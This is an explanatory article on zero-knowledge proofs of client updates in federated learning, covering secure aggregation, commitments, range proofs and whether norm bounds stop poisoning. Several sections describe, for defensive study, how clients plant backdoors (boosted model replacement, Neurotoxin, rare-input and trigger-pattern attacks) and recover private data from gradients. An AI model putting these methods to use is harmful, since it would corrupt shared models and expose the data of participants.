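# Zero-knowledge proofs of client updates in federated learning

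## Background: hidden updates, poisoning and the tools for proving

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only an update, which is the resulting change to the model's parameters. A central server combines the updates and sends out the improved model. Updates can reveal the data behind them, so many systems hide each one from the server cryptographically. The server then cannot tell when a device sends a harmful update. Zero-knowledge proofs of client updates are meant to address this problem. Along with its hidden update, the device sends a mathematical proof that the update meets some public condition, and the proof reveals nothing else about the update.

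### One training round

In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging. Google uses federated learning in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses it in the recogniser for "Hey Siri". The participants, or clients, can also be organisations, such as hospitals that are not allowed to pool their records. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) give typical figures for phones: a training round uses 50 to 5,000 devices from a population of at least a million, and a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. They expect 5% or more of the chosen devices to fail or drop out during a round.

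A training round t starts when the server picks a random set of clients and sends them the current global model, a long list of numbers wₜ. Client k holds nₖ training examples. It goes through them in small batches, and for each batch it computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest) and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. After one or more passes over its data it has a local model wₜ₊₁ᵏ. The server takes the average of the local models, weighted by how much data each client has:

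wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₜ₊₁ᵏ

where n is the total number of examples across the participating clients. The same rule in terms of updates, with Δₖ = wₜ₊₁ᵏ − wₜ, is wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ. Take a model with a single parameter, now at 0.5. A client with 100 examples moves it to 0.9 and a client with 300 examples moves it to 0.1. Their updates are +0.4 and −0.4, and the new global value is 0.5 + 0.25 · 0.4 − 0.75 · 0.4 = 0.3.

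Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not always produce a good network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images and averaged each pair. The average was bad when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on the second case, since every client in a training round starts from the same parameters wₜ.

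### Why clients hide their updates

The 2016 paper acknowledges in a footnote that an update can leak private data. If a model has one parameter per word and the client sends a plain gradient, the non-zero entries show exactly which words the user typed.

Neural network gradients can leak private inputs too, and for some networks the server can recover an input by dividing one gradient by another. A neuron in the first layer multiplies the inputs x by its weights, adds a bias, and passes the result on if it is positive. For one training example that activates the neuron, the weight gradient is c·x and the bias gradient is c. If the server sees a weight gradient of (−0.10, −0.35) and a bias gradient of −0.5, dividing the first by the second gives the client's private input, (0.2, 0.7).

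The gradients of the examples in a batch are added together, so the division works only at neurons that a single example activated. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) gets around this by repeatedly subtracting recovered examples from the total, which leaves other examples alone at some neuron. A server that did not tamper with the model recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. The attack works only if the client sends the gradient of one batch, without multi-step local training, and the network begins with a fully connected layer of the kind just described.

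In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) find much less risk in a different attack, in which the server guesses an input, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the client's. They judge reconstruction improbable against modern image classifiers and object detectors, even from a batch of one. They don't consider servers that tamper with the model, or attackers who have learned from similar data what the client's images probably look like. The two results are therefore compatible, and how much an update leaks depends heavily on the architecture and on how the client trains. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) also lists attacks that recover text from the gradients of language models, and attacks that accumulate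 leakage over many training rounds.

Uncertainty about leakage has practical consequences. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that the local model weights might expose personal information, and the providers did not extend the project.

### Masks that cancel

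Secure aggregation relies on the fact that the server can compute the average from the sum of the updates, without seeing any individual update. (For a weighted average, each client submits nₖ · Δₖ together with nₖ.) *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol in which every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the example below, clients A, B and C hold the updates 5, 3 and 9, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The masks are 40 for A and B, 71 for A and C, and 18 for B and C.

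| Client | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40 +71 | 116, wraps to 16 |
| B | 3 | −40 +18 | −19, wraps to 81 |
| C | 9 | −71 −18 | −80, wraps to 20 |

The server adds 16, 81 and 20 to get 117, which wraps to 17 modulo 100, the same total as 5 + 3 + 9. The masks cancel because each was added once and subtracted once. Individually, the three values the server receives look like random draws from 0 to 99.

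A real update has perhaps a million coordinates, so exchanging a mask of that length with every other client would use far too much bandwidth. Instead, each pair of clients agrees on a short seed through a standard key exchange, and both expand it into the full mask with a pseudorandom generator.

Dropouts are harder to handle. If C disappears before sending anything, the server holds 16 + 81 = 97, while A and B's true sum is 8. The extra 89 is the sum of the two masks they shared with C (71 + 18). To let the server remove such masks, every client splits its secret key into shares at the start and gives one to each of the others. Any t shares are enough to rebuild the key, and fewer than t reveal nothing about it. When C drops out, the remaining clients send the server their shares of C's key, and the server rebuilds the key, computes the 89 and subtracts it.

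But C may just have been slow. If its 20 arrives later, the server already knows both of C's masks and can compute 20 + 71 + 18 = 109, which wraps to 9, C's private update. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by having each client add a second mask, which it generates on its own, and split that mask's seed into shares as well. For any given client, the others reveal either the shares that remove its pairwise masks or the shares that remove its private mask, never both. For about a thousand clients with a million 16-bit coordinates each, the protocol needs only 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates unmasked. It takes four communication rounds, plus one more if the server may lie about who dropped out.

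Masking does not prevent every attack by a malicious server. In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) point out that a server could send specially crafted models to chosen clients to extract their data. They suggest that clients compare hashes (short fingerprints) of the models they received.

### What the server can no longer check

Now suppose B dishonestly submits 60 instead of 3. Its masked value becomes 60 − 40 + 18 = 38, which looks as random as 81 did. The server obtains the sum 74 and cannot tell whether a client sent an absurd value, let alone which one. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that an attacker can submit any erroneous parameters when the local model is fully hidden.

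In ordinary federated learning, the server could look for outliers or replace the average with a robust aggregation rule such as the median, which limits the effect of extreme values. Both defences need the individual updates, not just their sum. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, note that running such defences on hidden updates would require general-purpose secure computation among the clients, with prohibitive overhead.

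Inspecting the finished model is not a reliable substitute for checking client updates. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of verifiable federated learning by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, cites a theoretical result that an untrusted trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. That trainer controls the whole training process, which a single client does not, so the result shows the limits of testing a finished model more than it shows what one client can do.

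### Kinds of poisoning

Attacks differ in what the malicious client manipulates. In data poisoning, the client follows the training procedure faithfully but on bad data. For example, it might relabel its images of the digit 7 as 1. In model poisoning, the client ignores the procedure and crafts the update itself. The best-known example is model replacement, in which the attacker trains a local model with the behaviour it wants, then scales up the resulting update so that it dominates the average.

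Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack degrades the model in general. For example, a client can reverse every sign in its honest update before sending it, which pushes the model away from what it should learn. Lycklama and colleagues consider these attacks the lesser danger because the server eventually sees that accuracy is not improving. A backdoor is a targeted attack that leaves overall accuracy unchanged, so measuring accuracy does not reveal it. In one of their test cases, the poisoned model classifies green cars as birds but handles other images normally.

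An attacker can pursue either aim with either method. For example, a client can plant the green-car backdoor by mislabelling its photographs or by crafting its update directly. Crafting the update gives each client much more power.

### Commitments

A check on a hidden update has to refer to one definite update, or the client could prove something about one vector and submit another. Commitments provide this. The usual choice is the Pedersen commitment, which works in a group: a set of elements that one can multiply, chosen so that raising an element to a power is easy and finding the power afterwards (the discrete logarithm) is infeasible. Two elements g and h are public, and nobody knows which power of g gives h. To commit to a number x, the client draws a random r and publishes

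C = gˣ · hʳ

A toy version uses remainders after division by 23, with g = 2 and h = 3. Committing to 5 with r = 4 gives 2⁵ · 3⁴ = 2592, which leaves a remainder of 16. Committing to 3 with r = 2 gives 2³ · 3² = 72, which leaves a remainder of 3.

The client must not be able to change x after committing to it, and the server must not learn x. The toy example shows how these requirements conflict. The value 16 is also the remainder of 2⁷ · 3¹ = 384, so it could equally be a commitment to 7. Some r exists for every possible x, so the commitment is perfectly hiding: even unlimited computing power cannot extract x from C. It is binding only because a client in a group of realistic size cannot find a second pair (x, r) that gives the same C, which would amount to computing the discrete logarithm of h. In the toy group, anyone can find such a pair by trial.

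Pedersen commitments are also additively homomorphic, so multiplying two of them gives a commitment to the sum. In the toy example, 16 · 3 = 48 leaves the remainder 2, and so does 2⁸ · 3⁶, which is the commitment to 5 + 3 with randomness 4 + 2. In secure aggregation, the server can therefore multiply all the clients' commitments to obtain a commitment to the same sum that the aggregation reveals. With one public element per coordinate, hʳ · g₁ˣ¹ · g₂ˣ² · … commits to a whole vector in a single group element.

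### Zero-knowledge proofs

Suppose a client wants to show that it knows the numbers x and r inside C, without revealing them. A classic protocol has four steps:

1. The client draws random numbers a and b and sends T = gᵃ · hᵇ.
2. The server replies with a random challenge e.
3. The client answers with y = a + e·x and z = b + e·r.
4. The server accepts if gʸ · hᶻ = T · Cᵉ.

An honest client always passes, because both sides of the check are the same product. This property is completeness.

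Soundness means that a cheating client fails, except with negligible probability. Suppose a client could answer two different challenges, e and e′, after sending the same T. Subtracting its answers gives y − y′ = (e − e′)·x, from which anyone, including the client, can compute x. So a client that does not know x can prepare for at most one challenge, and in a real group its chance of guessing the right one is practically zero. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2018) uses the same idea in its security proof, where an imaginary observer rewinds the prover, gives it fresh challenges and extracts the secret.

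The third property, zero knowledge, holds because anyone can fake a transcript of this conversation without knowing x, by picking e, y and z first and then computing the T that makes the check pass. The fakes have the same distribution as real transcripts, so the server can't learn anything about x from a real one, provided the server chose its challenge at random.

A phone acting as the prover may lose its connection while waiting for a challenge. The Fiat–Shamir technique removes the wait by having the client compute the challenge e itself, as a hash of T and the public statement, so it can send the whole proof in one message. The client cannot control e, because any change to T changes e unpredictably. The hashed statement should include the training round number so that a client cannot reuse an old proof. Rizzini and colleagues make binding to the round a general requirement for evidence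 in federated learning.

### Range proofs and two proof systems

The protocol above shows that the client knows x, but x could still be enormous. A range proof shows that the committed number lies in a stated interval. The traditional construction works bit by bit. To prove that 5 lies between 0 and 7, the client commits separately to its binary digits 1, 0 and 1 (lowest first) in C₀, C₁ and C₂, and proves that each commitment hides a 0 or a 1. The server then checks that C₀ · C₁² · C₂⁴ = C. Three bits cannot form a number above 7, so B's 60 would fail. If the range includes negative numbers, the client shifts it. To prove that x lies between −4 and 3, the client proves that x + 4 lies between 0 and 7, and the server gets the commitment to x + 4 by multiplying C by g⁴.

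The size of these proofs grows in proportion to the number of bits. Bünz and colleagues report about 5 KB of range proof for two 32-bit amounts in a confidential Bitcoin-style transaction. At that rate, each client training a model with a million parameters would need to send about 2.5 GB of proof in every round.

Bulletproofs makes the proof much shorter. It turns the conditions on the bits into one claim about the inner product of two long vectors (multiply them entry by entry, then add up). The prover blinds the vectors with randomness to keep them secret, then folds them to avoid sending them in full. In each folding, the prover sends two group elements, receives a challenge, and uses it to combine the left half of each vector with the right half. This leaves a claim of the same form about vectors half as long. After log₂ n foldings, only two numbers remain. A range proof for an n-bit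 number takes 2·log₂ n + 9 elements, so 19 for 32 bits and 21 for 64, or under 700 bytes. Many range proofs can share one folding process, and the size of the combined proof grows only with the logarithm of their number. Proving and verifying still take time proportional to the total number of bits, though a server can verify faster by checking many proofs in a batch.

The main alternative is Groth16, named after Jens Groth's *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (2016). It is a SNARK, a type of very short proof for general computations. The prover writes the statement as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications. The proof is three group elements regardless of the circuit's size, and the verifier checks a single equation.

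| | Bulletproofs | Groth16 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof size | grows with the logarithm of the statement | constant, 3 group elements |
| Verification | time linear in the statement | one short equation |
| Setup | public random parameters, no trust needed | trusted, and new for each circuit |

A drawback of Groth16 is that someone has to generate its public parameters from secret random numbers and then destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs of false statements. In practice, a group of participants runs this setup jointly so that no one participant holds the secret. In federated learning, the server is often the only verifier and could run the setup alone, as forged proofs would mainly hurt the server. The clients would then have to check that the server had not rigged the public parameters to make their proofs leak information about their updates. Since the circuit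 fixes the number of model parameters it covers, a larger model generally requires a new circuit and another setup.

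## What a client can be asked to prove

Zero-knowledge proofs can cover almost any computable condition on a hidden update, so whoever sets up the training has to decide which conditions to require. Rizzini and colleagues distinguish four kinds of client statement in the systems they survey:

- **Data binding:** the client holds the dataset that it registered before training.
- **Training:** the client computed the update from its dataset by the declared training rule.
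- **Admission:** the update satisfies a declared condition, such as a norm bound.
- **Freshness:** the client's evidence belongs to the current training round and is not a replay.

### The statements as predicates

*PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) expresses every rule for clients as a predicate, a function that outputs 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it does not. The predicate takes a public statement, which every verifier can see, and a secret witness, which stays with the client. The client first evaluates the predicate and sends nothing if the result is 0. Otherwise it sends the public statement with a proof that it knows a witness for which the result is 1.

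In the table below, D is the client's dataset, Δ is its update, and r and s are random numbers. H is a commitment to the dataset, and C is a commitment to the update.

| Statement | Public | Secret | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data binding | H, the register of datasets | D, s | H = Commit(D; s), and H is on the register under this client's name |
| Training | H, C, global model wₜ, training rule | D, s, Δ, r | H = Commit(D; s), C = Commit(Δ; r), and Δ = Train(wₜ, D) − wₜ |
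| Admission | C, bound B | Δ, r | C = Commit(Δ; r) and ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ B |
| Freshness | the client, round and model named in the evidence | nothing | they match the actual client, current round and current model |

For the admission statement, the proof has to show that the client knows a suitable Δ and r. Proving that they exist is not enough, because every Pedersen commitment has some opening within the bound. For example, the toy commitment 16 opens to 5 as well as 7, so a client that committed to 7 could truthfully state that its commitment has an opening no larger than 5. For rules about committed data, George and colleagues therefore rely on knowledge soundness (only a prover that knows a witness can pass) and the binding property of the commitment.

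Real admission predicates have more parts. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), each client scales its vector to length 2^λ, where λ sets the precision, and rounds its d coordinates to whole numbers. The client commits to each coordinate, then proves that every coordinate lies between −2^λ and 2^λ and that the squared length lies between (2^λ − √d/2)² and (2^λ + √d/2)². The second range allows for rounding, which moves each coordinate by at most half a unit and so changes the length by at most √d/2. With λ = 10 and 10,000 coordinates, the length can be anywhere from 974 to 1,074.

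The training predicate needs a precise public rule. In *OPFL*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) include the algorithm, its settings, the data processing and the source of randomness in this rule. Their verifiers repeat the client's computation in a different environment, where even an honest computation gives slightly different numbers, so they accept any difference within limits calibrated beforehand instead of requiring exact equality.

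Freshness requires no secret. Lesaignoux and colleagues put the session and round identifiers into the Fiat–Shamir hash. The client's signature covers the same identifiers, which stops anyone from combining pieces of different submissions. In PoCoFL, the server also rejects a second message from the same client in one round.

### Which statements imply which

None of the four statements follows from the other three in general. Each submission below fails exactly one of them.

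| Submission | Data binding | Training | Admission | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct training on an unregistered dataset | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Random vector within the bound, from a client with a registered dataset | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| Correct training that produces an update longer than the bound | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| Last round's valid submission, sent again | holds | holds, for last round's model | holds | fails |

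Random vectors are most a problem for norm proofs, which show only that an update's length is within a bound. If the bound is 5, a client can pass without training by submitting the vector (1, −2, 3), whose length is about 3.7. Even a vector of zeros passes. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2020) proves that a client can free-ride by returning the global model unchanged in every round, which amounts to submitting a zero update. A minimum length would exclude the zero vector, but free-riders can disguise their updates. *FRIDA* (2024) describes one attack that adds noise to the global model and shrinks the noise over time, as real updates shrink during training.

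Registering a dataset does not help here, because the data-binding predicate does not cover the update. In VPFL, a 2024 system by Ma and colleagues, clients prove that they committed to their data before training and, separately, that their model parameters are below a threshold. Neither proof shows that the client used the data to produce the parameters, as Rizzini and colleagues point out, so a hospital could register genuine records and submit random numbers below the threshold.

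A training proof connects the data to the update, but it implies a norm bound only if the declared rule includes clipping. Suppose the bound B is 0.3 and honest training moves a one-parameter model by Δ = 0.4. The training proof is valid, but the update fails the admission check. If the rule requires multiplying any update longer than B by B/‖Δ‖₂, the result is 0.3 and the bound follows from the training proof. If the rule adds random noise for privacy after clipping, the update can exceed the bound again.

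Without data binding, a client can prove that it trained correctly and still choose a new dataset in every round. An attacker could look at the current model, search for examples that would push it in a harmful direction, and then train on them exactly as prescribed. George and colleagues suggest registering datasets when clients join, which prevents attackers from adapting their data to the model in each round. An attacker can still register poisoned data at the start and train on them honestly because, as George and colleagues note, a proof about committed data does not show that the data are genuine. *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) has a trusted auditor authenticate the data and combines this with a proof of training.

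A client can also reuse last round's update by committing to the same vector with new randomness and producing a new norm proof bound to the current round. In the toy group, committing to 5 gives 16 with r = 4 and 2 with r = 5, so a verifier cannot recognise the repeated value. *PoCQ* (2026) treats a node's reuse of an earlier commitment as a replay, and *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) compares hashes to flag nodes that resubmit an old model to avoid training. These checks catch only exact copies. A training proof that starts from the current model is stronger, because training from that model generally does not produce last round's update.

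The boundary between admission and training is less sharp than the four categories suggest. Rizzini and colleagues say that training is the only client statement that relates the dataset to the update. This is true if the admission condition is a norm bound, but George and colleagues also allow a condition on how well the new model performs on the client's committed data. That condition relates the update to the dataset without showing how the client computed the update.

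*Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the field differently, into proofs about client identity, local data, local training, model evaluation and aggregation. The middle three roughly match data binding, training and admission. The paper has no separate category for freshness, but it adds identity, which is assumed in the four client statements. Identity matters because an attacker with fifty registered clients can make fifty submissions under a limit of one per client. None of the systems that Rizzini and colleagues surveyed fully prevents this.

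### Who can check the evidence

Some evidence convinces only the server, some also convinces other clients or a designated outside auditor, and some convinces anyone. If the server is honest, it can keep inadmissible updates out of the model without other verifiers. Other verifiers matter when participants do not trust the server or later disagree about what happened.

Suppose a hospital complains that the server rejected its valid update, and the server replies that the proof failed. If the proof and its public inputs are on record, an auditor can settle the dispute by running the verification again, without seeing the hospital's data. But if only the server can check the proof, the auditor can't tell who is right.

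A saved proof does not always convince outsiders. Anyone can fake the transcript of an interactive proof, so the transcript convinces only the verifier who picked the challenge. Fiat–Shamir removes this problem, and George and colleagues require non-interactive proofs so that an auditor can repeat the checks from recorded messages. However, a server that ran the Groth16 setup alone could forge a proof for a client it was colluding with, so an auditor can't rely on the proofs from that setup, even though the server can.

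Other kinds of evidence limit the audience more directly:

- **Secret verification keys.** In VerifyNet and similar schemes, a trusted authority gives the participants secret parameters that they need for checking the server's work. Rizzini and colleagues exclude these schemes from their survey partly because a regulator without the parameters cannot verify anything, even afterwards.
- **Trusted hardware.** A protected area of a processor can sign a report identifying the code that it loaded. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and its certificates, and someone still has to review the code to confirm that it does what the federation agreed.
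- **Committees.** In OPFL, a committee repeats randomly chosen training steps using secure multi-party computation, which lets its members compute on data that none of them can see. It reveals only whether the update is eligible, so outsiders have to trust that most of the members are honest.

The audience also determines what has to stay secret. In the system that Lesaignoux and colleagues propose, the server sees every update, and the proofs hide them only from everyone else. The server can therefore measure each update's norm itself. Clients can add the norm proof described above so that outsiders do not have to assume that the server is not colluding with a client.

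Auditors also need a record that the server cannot rewrite. Lesaignoux and colleagues use an append-only bulletin board, which could be a blockchain. Rizzini and colleagues propose that clients add their submissions and evidence to the shared record as well as sending them to the server. A later audit can then establish who broke the rules, but any bad update the server accepted will already have affected the model.

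For organisations such as hospitals, the auditor may be a regulator. George and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and protect against data and model poisoning. These requirements take effect on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Public proofs could supply some of the evidence of compliance, but George and colleagues caution that a proof alone does not make a deployment lawful.

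### What existing systems prove

Rizzini and colleagues count how many of 13 systems address each client statement and each of three server statements. They also rate how easy each statement is to implement, where 5 is the easiest.

| Statement | Systems, of 13 | Ease, of 5 | Work grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client: data binding | 2 | 4 | dataset size |
| Client: training | 6 | 1 | training passes × dataset size × model size |
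| Client: admission | 5 | 3 | model size |
| Client: freshness | 1 | 5 | constant |
| Server: admitted the right updates | 2 | 4.5 | number of admitted clients |
| Server: combined them correctly | 10 | 2 | admitted clients × model size |
| Server: gave everyone the same result | 3 | 5 | constant |

Most systems address the two statements that Rizzini and colleagues rate hardest to prove in their survey. The researchers conclude that several easily proved guarantees are underused, but they describe their qualitative ratings as subjective.

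Four of the six systems that address training rely on trusted hardware. The other two use zero-knowledge proofs but handle only small models, such as a naive Bayes classifier and a neural network for the Iris flower dataset. The systems counted under admission include one that proves a model's accuracy on a test set, which is a very different condition from a norm bound.

The low counts for data binding and freshness are less certain. The survey counts two systems under data binding but elsewhere describes three as verifying data. It also describes replay protection in two systems that it does not count under freshness. Designers may treat including a round number as routine and not report it as a separate guarantee, in which case the freshness count of 1 understates how common these checks are.

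The survey's sample is also small, with thirteen systems chosen for relevance. Seven are cryptographic and six rely on hardware. The sample includes ACORN but leaves out RoFL, another system for checking hidden updates, so the counts give only a rough idea of how common each kind of proof is.

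## Whether limiting the size of updates stops poisoning

Norm bounds take less computation to check than most other defences, which is why Lycklama and colleagues built RoFL around them. Whether small updates can still do harm depends on how models learn, and researchers have given conflicting answers since 2018.

### The argument for a bound

The case for a norm bound has four premises:

1. In a plain average, a single client can outweigh all the others by sending a large enough update.
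2. If no update may be longer than B, and a fraction α of the clients in a training round are malicious, together they can move the average by at most αB.
3. Honest clients undo small harmful changes, because their own data push the model back.
4. The server picks clients at random from a large population, so an attacker with few devices seldom gets a turn.

The cap of αB follows from simple mathematics. If m clients take part and αm of them are malicious, each with an update of length at most B, then the malicious part of the average satisfies

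‖(1/m) · Σ Δₖ‖₂ ≤ (1/m) · αm · B = αB

where the sum runs over the malicious clients. With one attacker among 30 clients and a bound of 3, the cap is 0.1, however clever the attacker is. The formula does assume that all clients count equally. In a weighted average, a client can gain influence by overstating how much data it has, so the bound would have to cover nₖ · Δₖ instead of Δₖ alone. Giving every client the same weight also solves this, as Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks, point out.

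Random selection helps most when the population is large. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a realistic phone deployment has 10 million users or more, of whom the server picks 100 to 1,000 per round. If an attacker controls 1,000 of 10 million phones and the server picks 100, one of the attacker's phones takes part about once every 100 rounds. Hospitals and banks usually take part in every round, so random selection gives them no protection.

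Most of the dispute about norm bounds is over whether honest clients undo small harmful changes, which depends on what the attacker targets.

### Replacing the model in one round

Norm bounds work best against model replacement, the scaling attack from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). The attacker submits β · (w\* − wₜ), where w\* is its backdoored model, wₜ is the current global model and β is a boost factor. Sun and colleagues give the factor as

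β = Σₖ nₖ / (η · nₐ)

where nₐ is the attacker's number of training examples and η is a multiplier that the server applies to the average. With 30 equally weighted clients and η = 1, β is 30. This cancels the division by 30 in the average, so the new global model is w\* plus a thirtieth of the sum of the other clients' updates.

Suppose a one-parameter model has nearly converged at 0.5 and the attacker wants to move it to 0.9. Each of the 29 honest clients submits an update of −0.01.

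| Attacker's method | Attacker sends | Sum of 30 updates | Average | New global value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.004 | 0.504 |
| Scaling by 30, no bound | 12 | 11.71 | 0.390 | 0.890 |
| Scaling up to a bound of 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.010 | 0.510 |

Averaging almost eliminates the effect of an unscaled attack, but scaling the malicious update moves the model very close to the attacker's target in a single round. The bound cuts the attacker's contribution to 0.6 / 30 = 0.02 each round, which is αB. Even if the honest clients' updates stopped opposing the attacker's change, the attacker would need 20 rounds to move the parameter by 0.4.

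A server that sees the updates can shorten, or clip, one that is too long instead of rejecting it. It can't do this to a hidden update, so honest clients have to clip their own updates before proving that they meet the bound. Sun and colleagues treat rejecting and clipping as equivalent defences because they assume that the attacker knows the bound and always stays within it.

### What the RoFL experiments found

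Lycklama and colleagues tested norm bounds on Federated-MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In both, different clients held different kinds of data. The table gives the settings and the L2 norm bounds that mattered.

| | Federated-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, total and per round | 3,383 and 30 | 100 and 40 |
| Network | LeNet5 | ResNet-20 |
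| Backdoor on common inputs | 7s classified as 1s | green cars classified as birds |
| Backdoor on rare inputs | European-style 7s classified as 1s | Southwest Airlines planes classified as trucks |
| Bound that stopped a one-round attack | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Bound that stopped one client attacking in every round | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Bound that was too loose | 10 | 30 |
| Bound that slowed training | 0.1 | 1.0 |

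The attackers knew the bound and used three methods to make the most of it:

- **Projected gradient descent:** after each training step, the attacker pulls its update back to a length that will still meet the bound after scaling.
- **Neurotoxin:** the attacker changes only parameters that honest clients seldom change, so that later updates are less likely to overwrite the backdoor.
- **Anticipate:** the attacker simulates several future training rounds, including the honest clients' updates, and crafts an update that will still work after them.

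In the one-round test on common inputs, a single client attacked in round 5, when the model was already accurate. Without a bound, it installed the backdoor by multiplying its update by 30 on the digits and by 100 on the photographs. The bounds in the table stopped all three adaptive methods.

A client that attacks in every round is more dangerous. Without a bound, it kept backdoor accuracy (the share of target images that the model misclassifies as the attacker wants) above 95% on the digits and above 80% on the photographs. Suitable bounds prevented this with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy, again for all three methods. The methods' results differed greatly only when the bound was too loose.

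The protection weakens as the number of attackers grows. With a bound of 1.5 times the median update length, the digit backdoor had almost no success when attackers made up 6.6% of each round's clients, but succeeded more than half the time at 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was low with up to 5% attackers and above half with 50%. This is unsurprising given the formula. On the digits, 26.7% is eight clients out of 30, and eight updates at the bound can have a combined length of up to 12 times the median. The 22 honest updates have more total length, but they point in different directions and partly cancel.

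Lycklama and colleagues also compared model poisoning, in which clients craft their updates, with data poisoning. Under the bound, data poisoning reached at least 60% of the Anticipate attack's backdoor accuracy on common inputs. They conclude that a bound can leave model poisoning little more effective than data poisoning, though a shortfall of up to 40% is larger than that suggests. The comparison still matters for deciding what clients should prove, because even a proof of honest training does not stop data poisoning.

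### Choosing the bound

A good bound is slightly above the length of a typical honest update, and the margin between a safe bound and an unsafe one can be narrow. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, also on handwritten digits with 30 clients per round, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2 in most rounds. A bound of 3 stopped an attacker who took part in every round, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a bound of 5 failed to stop the attacker.

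No single bound suits every deployment, because update lengths depend on the model, the training settings and the clients' data. Updates also shrink as the model converges, so a fixed bound that fits the early rounds later allows attackers to send updates that are increasingly large compared with honest ones.

Lycklama and colleagues therefore recalculate the bound during training from the median of the clients' update lengths. The clients report these lengths, and the server doesn't need to verify them. If five clients report 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 50, the mean is 10.44, which is too loose to be a useful bound, while the median is 0.6. A bound equal to the median would exclude about half of the updates, so the server multiplies the median by 1.5, which gives 0.9 here. In the experiments, this rule produced bounds between 0.24 and 0.86 on Federated-MNIST and between 1.96 and 2.81 on CIFAR-10,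 and it stopped the attacks on common inputs without slowing training.

False reports can still shift a median, but attackers need half of the clients to push it above every honest value. If eight of 30 clients report enormous lengths, the median rises from the 50th percentile of the honest lengths to roughly the 70th. Reporting the lengths also reveals a little about each client, but Lycklama and colleagues consider the loss of privacy marginal.

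A bound that is too tight makes honest clients shrink their updates so much that the model learns more slowly. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* describes this trade-off for a word-prediction model, where the server clipped updates and added random noise. The backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled 5% of the participants in a single round, and settings strict enough to stop it greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary word prediction.

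### Backdoors on rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues showed in *Attack of the Tails* (2020) how to plant backdoors without large updates. Their attacks target inputs from the tail of the data distribution, meaning inputs that the model would normally classify correctly but that honest clients rarely have. For images, they used Southwest Airlines planes, which do not appear in CIFAR-10, and 7s from old Swedish church records. In text, they targeted positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos, which the backdoored model classified as negative.

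One version of the attack needs only data poisoning: the attacker mixes mislabelled rare examples with ordinary ones and trains as usual. In another version, the attacker keeps its model within a fixed distance of the global model throughout training, so the update always meets the norm bound. With an attack every ten rounds, both versions succeeded despite norm clipping.

The RoFL experiments support this finding and help explain it. When updates were limited to 1.5 times the median size, one client attacking in every round reached 50% success on rare inputs after 75 rounds on Federated-MNIST and 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. Its success on common inputs stayed below 10%. A single malicious update failed on both kinds of input.

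The difference comes from whether honest clients' later updates correct the error. If an attacker teaches the model that green cars are birds, updates from honest clients with photographs of green cars move the model back. Few or no honest clients have photographs of Southwest planes, so their updates do little to correct that error. In the one-parameter example, an attacker limited to 0.02 per round covers the full distance of 0.4 in 20 rounds if no honest updates counteract the change. The cap of αB applies to each round, so over T rounds the attacker can move the model by up to T·αB.

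Two further tests are consistent with this explanation. Lycklama and colleagues used images of pure random noise as targets, and the model learned the attacker's labels for them almost perfectly in under 100 rounds. Wang and colleagues gave some honest clients correctly labelled copies of the rare examples, which weakened the attack, but it remained fairly strong even when honest clients held half of the examples.

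An attacker can create a rare input instead of finding one. Adding a small pattern of pixels to an ordinary 7 produces an image that no honest client has. When Lycklama and colleagues added such a pattern to their common targets, backdoor accuracy rose by more than 85 percentage points on the digits and 25 on the photographs. However, the attacker must also be able to add the pattern to inputs when people use the finished model, which is easy for someone uploading an image but hard if the target is somebody else's photograph.

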